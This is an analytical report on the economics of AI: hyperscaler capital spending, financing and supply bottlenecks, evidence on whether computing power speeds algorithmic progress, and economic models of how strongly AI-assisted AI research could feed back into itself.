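The largest buyers are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that their combined capital spending has grown 70% a year since March 2023, reaching nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion expected from the trend.

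Spending growth has sped up since the start of the decade. FactSet (2026) estimates that the five companies' capital spending rose from $95 billion in the 2020 financial year to around $490 billion in the year to May 2026, an average increase of less than 40% a year. That average includes the faster 70% trend that began in 2023, so growth before then must have been below 40%. Chip sales also surged in 2023, as the identity implies.

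Analysts expected spending growth to slow in 2026. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) reported a widespread forecast of 36% growth. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 then rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. They had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves at most $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, about the same as in the third.

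IEEE ComSoc attributes about 75% of the five companies' planned spending to AI. Applying that share to the latest plans gives roughly $550 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so $550 billion would pay for about 14 GW. Some of the spending will add power demand only later, because companies also pay for future capacity through leases and power contracts, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes.

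Total investment in data centres is larger because other companies build them too. Asianet Newsable reports the IEA's estimate of $565 billion worldwide in 2025. This figure covers data centres of all kinds, so it cannot replace spending on AI chips in the identity.

AI developers' own spending has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing is tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with a reported $16 billion in 2025.

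Most of that money is rent for chips that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others have bought, so adding it to those companies' capital spending would count the same chips twice. The developers' faster growth mainly reflects their use of a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that if that share stopped growing, the industry's capital spending would have to more than double each year for the developers' computing capacity to keep growing 4x a year. If price-performance improved 1.49x a year, spending would have to rise 2.7x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029.

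### Why companies spend so much

The identities show that spending raises capacity, but they don't explain why companies spend. Revenue is one possible reason. Epoch AI found that after each company reached $1 billion in annualised revenue (the latest month or quarter scaled up to a year), revenue grew 10x a year at Anthropic and 3.4x a year at OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

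Demand also seems to exceed supply. The Epoch Brief tentatively estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing 3x to 4x a year and demand for them about 10x. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026, whereas it should have fallen if companies had built too much.

But much of the spending came before the revenue. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that the five largest buyers' capital spending has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue since 2021. Expected revenue explains the growth in spending better than current revenue does.

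OpenAI spent about $9 billion of its $16 billion computing budget on research and development in 2025, if the two reported figures are comparable. Research computing earns nothing immediately, so OpenAI must expect it to pay off later. One source of such expectations is belief in scaling, the idea that more computation will keep producing better models.

Rivalry could push spending even higher. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI presented its lead in computing as a reason to invest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that his company was spending somewhat less than some competitors. Two months later, Anthropic committed to pay Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 GW of capacity (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026).

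That sequence could reflect rivalry, but it could also reflect a sudden rise in demand from the company's own customers. And xAI has rented its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor, which it would not have done if it cared only about outbuilding its rivals.

Cheap finance is the weakest explanation for how the boom began, because spending took off in 2023, after interest rates had risen steeply, and the largest buyers had plenty of cash. Borrowing has since become more important. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that the five companies issued $136 billion of debt in 2025, enough to cover about a third of their capital spending, and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026.

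The four explanations overlap. For example, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic when Anthropic made its commitment, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more. So some of Amazon's future cloud revenue will come from a customer it helped to finance. Still, the explanations imply different responses to a shock.

| Main reason for spending | If finance tightens | If chips, memory or grid connections stay short |
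|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Companies with paying customers keep buying, at the pace their income allows | Customers pay more, and the extra income supports further spending |
| Belief in scaling | Developers cut research that lenders will not fund | Developers reserve scarce chips for research and training |
| Rivalry | Weaker companies drop out, and the others can then slow down | Companies outbid each other and sign longer contracts |
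| Cheap finance | Spending falls quickly, even where demand is strong | Borrowed money pushes up prices, and lenders withdraw if delays reduce returns |

### If finance tightens

The five largest buyers are close to needing outside money to increase their spending any further. Epoch AI found that their capital spending grew 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while their cash from operations grew 23% a year. If those trends continued, spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though the date shifts by about a quarter depending on the method. All five companies were still profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over several years.

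If lenders and shareholders stopped providing more funding, spending could grow only as fast as cash flow. Growth in new capacity and new power demand would then follow from the identities, assuming chips keep improving at the recent rate.

| Growth in spending | New computing capacity | New power demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x a year (recent trend) | 2.5x | 1.8x |
| 1.23x a year (cash flow) | 1.8x | 1.3x |
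| None | 1.5x | 1.06x |

Even with flat spending, companies would add 49% more computing each year than the year before, but the amount of power they add each year would barely grow. Tighter funding should therefore slow growth in both, with growth in power additions falling closer to zero. Total computing capacity and electricity use would keep rising in every case, since these figures describe yearly additions.

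The cost of borrowing probably matters less than whether companies can borrow at all. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's financing identifies nearly $50 billion of debt, including $34.5 billion for Google chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google, promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The interest rate is 5.75% on the largest protected part and 8.5% on the unprotected part. For a loan repaid in five equal yearly payments, moving from the lower rate to the higher one would raise each payment by only about 8%, because most of each payment repays the amount borrowed.

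Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. Investors lent against Anthropic's future payments when its revenue was much smaller, which is good evidence that they are willing to lend but weaker evidence of how they would behave in a downturn, when Broadcom and Google, which guaranteed most of this debt, might also be selling fewer chips. S&P Global (2026) expects the investment cycle to turn when the next investment no longer returns more than it costs to finance.

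### When supply limits what money can buy

Shortages can break the link between spending and capacity. Suppose chip-makers can only double the computing power they deliver in a year, but buyers raise spending by 75%. Price-performance then improves by

2 / 1.75 = 1.14

instead of 1.49x, because part of the extra money pays for higher prices. Spending would look like a strong driver on a chart, even though factories were setting the pace.

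Chip production shows signs of this. Epoch AI identified advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip, and high-bandwidth memory as the main bottlenecks in 2025, ahead of the processors themselves. Memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis. Higher memory prices, more memory in each chip, or both could explain the rise.

Grid connections limit capacity at a later stage, when a company already owns chips but has nowhere to plug them in. Chip sales would then keep rising while operating capacity and electricity use lagged. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that power lines can take three to five times as long to build as renewable power plants. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so most owners would rather pay high power prices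 than leave $38 billion of equipment idle. But paying more for electricity would not shorten the wait for power lines.

In October 2026, Microsoft cut its expected capital spending by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because of delays in capacity from other companies, not a lack of money. The cut was only 3%, so shortages were not yet reducing Microsoft's total spending by much.

If supply is the tighter limit, a cut in funding might at first reduce chip prices more than deliveries, because other buyers would take the chips. If finance is the tighter limit, deliveries would fall immediately. Chip prices and delivery times therefore help to show which limit is tighter, which can't be determined from spending totals alone.

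### Whether spending explains the growth in papers

No comparable identity links spending to research papers, because no technology determines the number of papers per dollar in the way that chip design determines price-performance. Papers at five leading conferences grew 1.26x a year between 2014 and 2024. If spending had grown 1.7x a year over that period, papers per dollar would have fallen by a quarter every year. That decline would be weak evidence about researchers' productivity, since most of the money went to chips that serve customers.

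Spending can still affect research output through hiring. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that the number of employees grows 2x a year at OpenAI, 2.4x at Anthropic and 1.4x at Google DeepMind. But these totals include sales and support staff, and companies wrote only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024. In its breakdown of spending at AI companies, Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the new money pays for researchers.

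The timing also suggests that the growth in papers has other causes. The number of conference papers had been increasing for years before capital spending rose sharply in 2023. Growth has since been faster at some venues, such as ICLR, but that may be partly because language models now help authors write and publicity about AI draws newcomers into the field. Spending contributed indirectly to both by paying for the models and the products that attracted attention, but we can't infer from this how many papers a given increase in spending should produce.

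A fall in capital spending would be a clearer test of spending's role. Additions of computing capacity would have to slow unless price-performance improved enough to compensate, and additions of power capacity would usually slow in turn. The number of papers could keep rising for years, because students already in training would still need to publish and many projects need few chips.

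## Evidence on whether more computing power causes faster research progress

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) claims that computing power could speed up AI progress in two ways. Developers can train larger models, which perform better even without new ideas, and researchers can run more and bigger experiments to test their ideas. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data centre investments, betting that computing power will remain important.

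The evidence that larger training runs improve models is strong, because developers can train models of several sizes with the same methods and compare them, as they did with the Llama and Qwen families. It is harder to establish how much the computing power used for experiments speeds up research, because nobody can rerun the last decade of AI research with fewer chips and compare the results.

### Retraining models without later innovations

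Analysts usually treat better methods and computing power as separate causes of progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tests whether they are separate. The researchers trained small language models (1.6 million to 29 million parameters) with and without particular innovations. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

The researchers first changed one component at a time and measured how much computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training, and the method for representing word order. Most changes reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

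The researchers also compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. With all the tested innovations together, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the innovations partly overlap. Adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested, such as better data, raised the total to only about 76 times, whereas the trend estimated by Ho and colleagues (2024) implies 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

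To see whether scale could explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at a dozen or more sizes and fitted

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−s)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. The exponent s sets how fast the rest of the loss falls as computation grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for one with several components changed back to 2017 versions, and 0.067 for the LSTM.

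The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale because their scaling exponents differ. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9x at a high loss to 29x at a lower one. The innovations made since 2017 saved much the same proportion of compute at every size.

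Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a total saving of 3,360x.

| Source of the saving | Size at 2023 scale | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to Transformers | 352x | Yes |
| Dividing computation better between parameters and data | 3.7x | Yes |
| Other innovations combined | 2.6x | Little or not at all |

The two that grow with scale account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

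The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The largest experiment used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP (calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens), so the extrapolation covers a factor of about 65,000 in compute. If the gap between the exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, instead of 3,360x. LSTMs might also improve faster with scale if they were better tuned, since few researchers have studied how to scale them.

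Other evidence is mixed. Ho and colleagues found little sign in data from published models that innovations had changed the scaling exponents. But those data came from many developers' models, while Gundlach and colleagues could hold most other choices fixed in their experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) supports the experimental results. In its small-scale tests, some innovations improved the model, while those classed as dependent on computing power had no effect or made it slightly worse.

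### Why methods and computing are hard to separate

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually assume that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Dividing capability by T then gives A. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A is 100 and T is 10, so capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling T raises capability to 20 × 20 = 400. An analyst who divided capability by T would get 10 before and 20 after, and would conclude that methods had become twice as good, although they had not changed. Doubling A instead would have had no effect until T caught up.

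The truth probably lies between the two formulas. The Transformer was an invention, and extra computing alone would not have turned an LSTM into one. But developers got more out of it by training later models with more computation. Growth in computing can therefore cause part of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency without any new research, so the two growth rates are not independent evidence of progress.

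The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models that all use the same modern design, with training compute growing each year. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. For a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP, all the innovations since 2012 might improve efficiency only about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give in ten years.

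*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because developers were increasing computing power. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well on a fixed computing budget. Past experience may therefore exaggerate how much a halt in that growth would slow research.

### A model of what happens if computing slows

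*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* derives how much capability growth would slow if computing grew more slowly. It uses the model described earlier, in which task length depends on effective compute, computing for experiments determines how fast methods improve, and experiments and training take fixed shares of total computing. It also assumes that task length and total computing for research and training each grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions, a given percentage increase in effective compute always has the same percentage effect on task length, so halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of task length.

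The paper measures growth in computing power by estimating OpenAI's spending on research computing from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converting dollars to FLOP. The conversion relies on guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how heavily it used them.

The paper uses OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in the press, for the years to 2030. Under these projections, growth in computing slows from about 2028. As a result, AI would complete month-long tasks at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

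Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later would take two years, and one due three years later would take six.

The forecast's premise about experiments assumes that computing drives research, so the forecast cannot be evidence for that claim. The paper acknowledges that this premise is open to dispute and that it rules out AI systems speeding up research without more chips.

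An appendix adds researchers to the model. With the paper's estimates, the growth rate of task length is proportional to

1.31 × growth of computing + 0.64 × growth of research labour

where both growth rates are logarithmic. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year, halving the growth rate of computing slows task length by about 45% instead of 50%. The conclusion therefore survives ordinary hiring, but faster growth in labour could overturn it. If computing had been growing 3.3x a year, about the rate for task length, research labour would have to grow about 5.5x a year to cancel out the slowdown. Companies couldn't hire people that fast for long, though AI systems might supply the extra labour.

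Training compute may also have less effect on task length at larger scales, and there are hints of this in the biggest Llama and Qwen models. Accounting for this increases the estimated delay in reaching week-long tasks, at a 50% success rate, from two years to seven.

METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI systems can complete have risen faster since 2024, which challenges the premise of constant growth. Training compute, however, shows little sign of acceleration. If computing for research also kept growing steadily, the model could explain the faster rise only if the parameters it treats as constant had changed, perhaps because of reasoning models. A ratio fitted to data from 2018–2025 would then be a poor guide to a later slowdown.

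### Whether researchers can replace computing

The forecast depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory increases its computing per researcher by σ%. When σ is 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing, so adding researchers without adding chips doesn't help. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

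The table shows how much research effort would grow if a laboratory added researchers but no chips, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 35x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x |

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared computing per employee with wages and the price of renting chips, and estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, a tenfold fall in the price of computing relative to wages leads to about 380 times as much computing per researcher.

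They also considered that researchers may need experiments close to the size of the leading models, and that such experiments become more expensive as models grow. If those models also grow 380-fold, each researcher can run only as many experiments as before, and the cheaper chips have not replaced any researchers. With this adjustment, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

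Neither result is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute. They assumed research compute equalled one-third of training compute at every company in every year. In the adjusted version, training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out. The estimate then depends only on how the number of employees varied with prices and training compute.

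*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different ratio, based on an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, nine times as much as went to final training runs. An incorrect ratio distorts the estimates only if it changes over time.

Another weakness of the σ estimate of 2.58 is that the regression largely compares two trends, the falling price of chips relative to researchers and the rising amount of computing per researcher. Calculating chip prices another way reduces the estimate to 0.89, which would make computing and researchers weak complements. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the data cannot show whether σ is above or below 1.

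Later work has not settled the question. Tadepalli notes that computing for experiments could be a strong complement to researchers, and so a bottleneck, but leaves this out of the model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and proposes that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. Because that experiment would be expensive, the paper also suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but they would at least distinguish the two inputs, which have grown together at most companies.

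### How much computation innovations needed

If computing power limits research, important innovations should have needed a lot of it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this with 36 innovations that developers used in the main training stage of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or the models they built on. Barnett added up the computation used in the experiments of the paper that introduced each innovation.

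Many innovations took little computing power to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper ran on one machine with eight chips and used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/500,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation. Some of these nine are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Researchers can check them without training a whole model, although they may need many chips at once.

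Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a limit on computing. They could have developed about half with no more computation than was used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A limit of eight H100 GPUs would also have allowed about half. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The estimates leave out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each innovation and later tests at larger scale. They also leave out innovations that laboratories kept secret, which may have needed more computing. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips could probably have run smaller experiments, so the totals don't show the minimum each innovation required.

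Among innovations that took significant computation, the amount used grew 2.53x a year (95% confidence interval 1.86x to 3.38x), while training compute for the leading language models has grown 5x a year. If innovations always needed experiments at close to full scale, both should have grown at about the same rate. The slower growth is therefore evidence against the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate, at least for published research.

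But innovations have been using more computation. If the trend continued, the median among those using a significant amount would reach about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a limit on computation that would not have hindered past research could start to slow progress.

The two studies suggest that computing power matters less for inventing a method than for getting the full benefit from it. The Transformer took little computation to develop, but most of its estimated advantage over LSTMs appears only at scales far larger than those in the original experiments.

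### Academic groups and export controls

Comparing research groups that had different amounts of computing power in the same period could help separate its effect from the general trend. University groups generally have far fewer chips than leading companies. In Stanford HAI's counts, companies produce most notable models but write only a small share of AI publications. A shortage of chips may therefore keep universities from building leading models without stopping them from publishing. But companies also have more money and more reason to keep their research secret, so these differences in output don't measure the effect of computing power alone.

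*Rethinking LLM Advancement* found that an innovation that helps only large models can look useless in a small test. A group with few chips might therefore abandon it. This would affect which ideas the group pursued, even if it published as many papers as before.

A better test would compare university groups that gained access to a new computing cluster with similar groups that applied but were turned down. If more computing power speeds up research, the groups that gained access should later produce more methods that other researchers adopt than the others do. Counting papers would be less informative, because extra chips might lead to bigger projects rather than more projects.

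US export controls on AI chips offer another possible test, because they change how much computing power Chinese developers can buy for reasons unrelated to any one research project. If a lack of computing power slows research, improvement in methods developed in China should have slowed after the controls relative to improvement elsewhere.

Barnett expects the controls to have little effect on algorithmic progress, because rival states probably already have enough hardware for the necessary experiments. Barnett infers this from the 36 innovations and did not compare progress before and after the controls. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, which shows that a Chinese company can contribute useful methods despite the controls. That count doesn't show how many more DeepSeek would have found with unlimited access to chips, and the share may be too high because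 companies tend to cite their own work.

Even a careful before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret. Chinese researchers can read papers from countries with more chips, so their methods could keep improving even if their own research slowed. A shortage might also lead them to develop methods that use less computation, as Barnett suggests. Measured efficiency could then rise while their most capable models fell behind. The controls also affect both training and experiments, so if capability grew more slowly, it would be unclear which effect was responsible.

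### How research attracts computing

Research can also increase computing, because good results give companies and investors a reason to buy more chips. The Transformer probably did this by raising the return on larger training runs. In the curves Gundlach and colleagues fitted, ten times as much computation reduces an LSTM's avoidable loss by 14% and a modern Transformer's by 19%.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a model in which better AI raises a company's revenue, which pays for more computing, which improves its AI again. The paper describes such effects within companies as already obvious but has no good estimate of their size. AI developers' budgets still come largely from outside investors, so the effect of better AI on computing spending depends on what investors expect as well as on what customers pay.

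This feedback can make the effect of computing look larger than it is. Suppose a new method makes a company's models 10% better, and investors respond by increasing its computing budget by 8%, which improves the models by another 4%. Someone who compared only the budget increase with the total improvement of about 14% would attribute all of the improvement to computing, although computing caused less than a third of it.

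Construction delays could help show whether more computing power speeds up research or successful research leads developers to acquire more computing power. When a data centre opens late because of a missing transformer or grid connection, the developer has less computing power than it planned for, and its recent research results did not cause the shortfall. If computing power drives research, progress should slow at the affected developers compared with those whose sites opened on time. To test this, outsiders would need to know how much computing power each developer used for experiments over time, which is among the data that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls on AI companies to publish.

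## Whether AI's help with AI research has become a shared driver

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research. Better models help researchers find better methods, which can produce still better models without waiting for new chips. A strong enough loop would speed up research directly. It could also speed up growth in computing power and energy use, because better AI attracts investment. Many people call this loop recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about how strong it must be to qualify.

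### Research as production

Economists often treat research as a kind of production, in which effort goes in and better technology comes out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies to AI a standard model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology (for AI, algorithmic efficiency), R is research effort and c is a constant. As in the model of task length, λ measures the returns to extra effort and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find.

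In the example below, c, λ and β all equal 1, so each year's growth is R divided by A. Technology and effort both start at 1, and the columns show the level of technology under three assumptions about effort.

| Year | Effort stays at 1 | Effort doubles every year | Effort equals A^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 76 |

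With constant effort, growth falls from 100% in the first year to 25% in the fourth. If effort doubles every year, growth stays at 100%. In the last column, the extra effort comes from better technology, and growth rises from 100% to almost 400%.

More generally, if AI supplies the effort and R is proportional to A^φ, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λφ − β). As A grows, the growth rate falls if λφ is less than β, stays constant if they are equal, and rises if λφ is greater.

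Until recently, people had to supply nearly all the extra effort. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much several industries had needed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers in the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. That is growth of about 7% a year, for chips whose density doubled every two years. If λ is 1, then

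β = ln 1.07 / (ln 2 / 2) = 0.07 / 0.35 = 0.2

A workforce of the 1970s' size, facing the problems of the 2010s, would have needed 36 years for a single doubling.

According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up but that each further step requires more research spending. They concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find too.

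### The argument for 25-fold growth in research effort

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could transform research simply by adding a great deal of effort. According to the paper, once AI's research effort matches people's, its growth of at least 25x a year should produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. The argument depends on several premises.

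Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide, while AI's cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast. The 500 comes from comparing percentages. AI's growth of 25x a year is a rise of 2,400%, which is 500 times 4.8%. This method exaggerates the gap. In logarithmic rates, which compound correctly, 25x a year is about 66 times as fast as 5%.

The gap is much smaller for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew 2x to 3x a year and that the supply of chips grew about 3.3x. If effort in AI research already triples each year, a rise to 25x would multiply its logarithmic growth rate by 2.9, not 66. AI's help could therefore change fields where effort grows more slowly more than it changes AI research.

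The argument also assumes that several trends in AI continue. Training compute grows about 4.5x a year, and better methods cut the computation needed by 3x. Improvements after the main training run, such as better use of tools, contribute another 3x. Multiplied together, these come to about 40x, though the paper gives a more cautious figure of more than 30x.

That product describes how capable the best models are, but research effort also depends on how much work AI systems can do in total. Electricity use gives a rough check on the 25x figure. AI's electricity use grew between 1.5x and 1.84x in 2025, and the IEA estimates that energy per task has been falling at least tenfold a year. At those rates, AI systems could do at least 15 to 18 times as many tasks of a fixed kind each year, which makes 25x plausible.

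It is less clear that these rates will last. The 3x figure for improvements after training is an informal estimate by the AI developer Anthropic. According to the paper, estimates of recent growth in training compute are also very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x a year for 2022 to 2024. Spending on the largest training runs can't keep growing faster than the budgets that pay for them.

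A further premise is that AI can replace human researchers rather than help with part of their work. Suppose AI could do 90% of a research project instantly but people still had to do the other 10%. The project would finish ten times faster, and more AI effort would not speed it up further. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick only the apples within its reach. The robot clears the low branches quickly and then contributes little until a taller robot arrives.

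Finally, extra effort has to produce extra progress. Diminishing returns are a weaker objection to this than they seem. In the production model with fixed λ and β, technology's long-run growth rate is proportional to the logarithmic growth rate of effort, so raising effort's growth rate 66-fold would raise technology's by the same factor, however large β is. The tenfold speed-up in the paper's forecast requires only 15% of that increase.

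Shortages of other inputs are a more serious objection, because they lower λ itself. If thinking and experiments are hard to substitute for each other, a hundred times as much thinking might only double research effort. The paper partly accepts this objection and predicts less dramatic progress in fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, than in fields such as mathematics.

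### How strong the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, estimates how close AI research is to accelerating without help from outside. Its test for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple each year, as the paper assumes, the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. A "unit of efficiency" is a 2.7x increase (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale), which raises a model's ECI score by about 6.5 points. The test therefore requires each ECI point to add at least 1 / 6.5, or 15%, to research effort.

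For the actual gain, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers at the time of the earlier model. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9% a point. The paper concludes that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it appears to be strengthening.

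A loop below the threshold can still speed up research a good deal. With these figures, a 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to another 0.56% through better AI, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of 1% / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. AI's help could roughly double the pace of progress in the long run, but the loop would not sustain itself, so progress would slow again if growth in staff and computing stopped.

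The conclusion depends on assumptions that can't be settled with the data. According to the paper, staff probably overestimated their gains, and labour is only part of research effort. The paper also cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If AI multiplies only that third, each ECI point adds just 3% to research effort. But some estimates put the improvement in methods at 10x a year instead of 3x, which would raise the return to research to 2.1.

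| Assumptions | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain | Strength of loop (1 is self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's values | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| AI multiplies only the labour third | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| Methods improve 10x a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Both changes | 7% | 3% | 0.39 |

One plausible change puts the loop above the threshold for sustaining itself, and another leaves it more than five times too weak. Ramez Naam reached a similarly low estimate in September, judging in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

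In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call its calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The loop could also strengthen for a while and then stall, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls a growth spurt. Suppose training has two parts that each cost 1 unit, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times cheaper reduces the total cost from 2 to 1.1, a gain of 1.8x. Even making it free would only raise the gain to 2x. The paper expects AI to help most with tasks where a computer can easily check the result, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

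### What the laboratories report

Laboratories' own figures leave little doubt that their researchers use AI much more than they did a year ago. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Humans still supervise the tasks Claude leads, and Naam points out that the same data include no research tasks that AI completed autonomously.

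According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic also says that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it released a preview of its coding agent. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because an engineer with an AI assistant may write more code for the same result.

Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. Spending was near zero in February 2026, about $50 in April and $150 in June. It levelled off until late July, then rose to about $600 by the end of August. From April, it doubled about every six weeks on average. Willison guesses that the late jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

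OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That means it doubled every 27 days, faster than any of the computing or energy series. But the share must have started below 1% to grow that much, so most of the growth is early adoption of a new tool. Like the daily spending, the share measures research input, not output.

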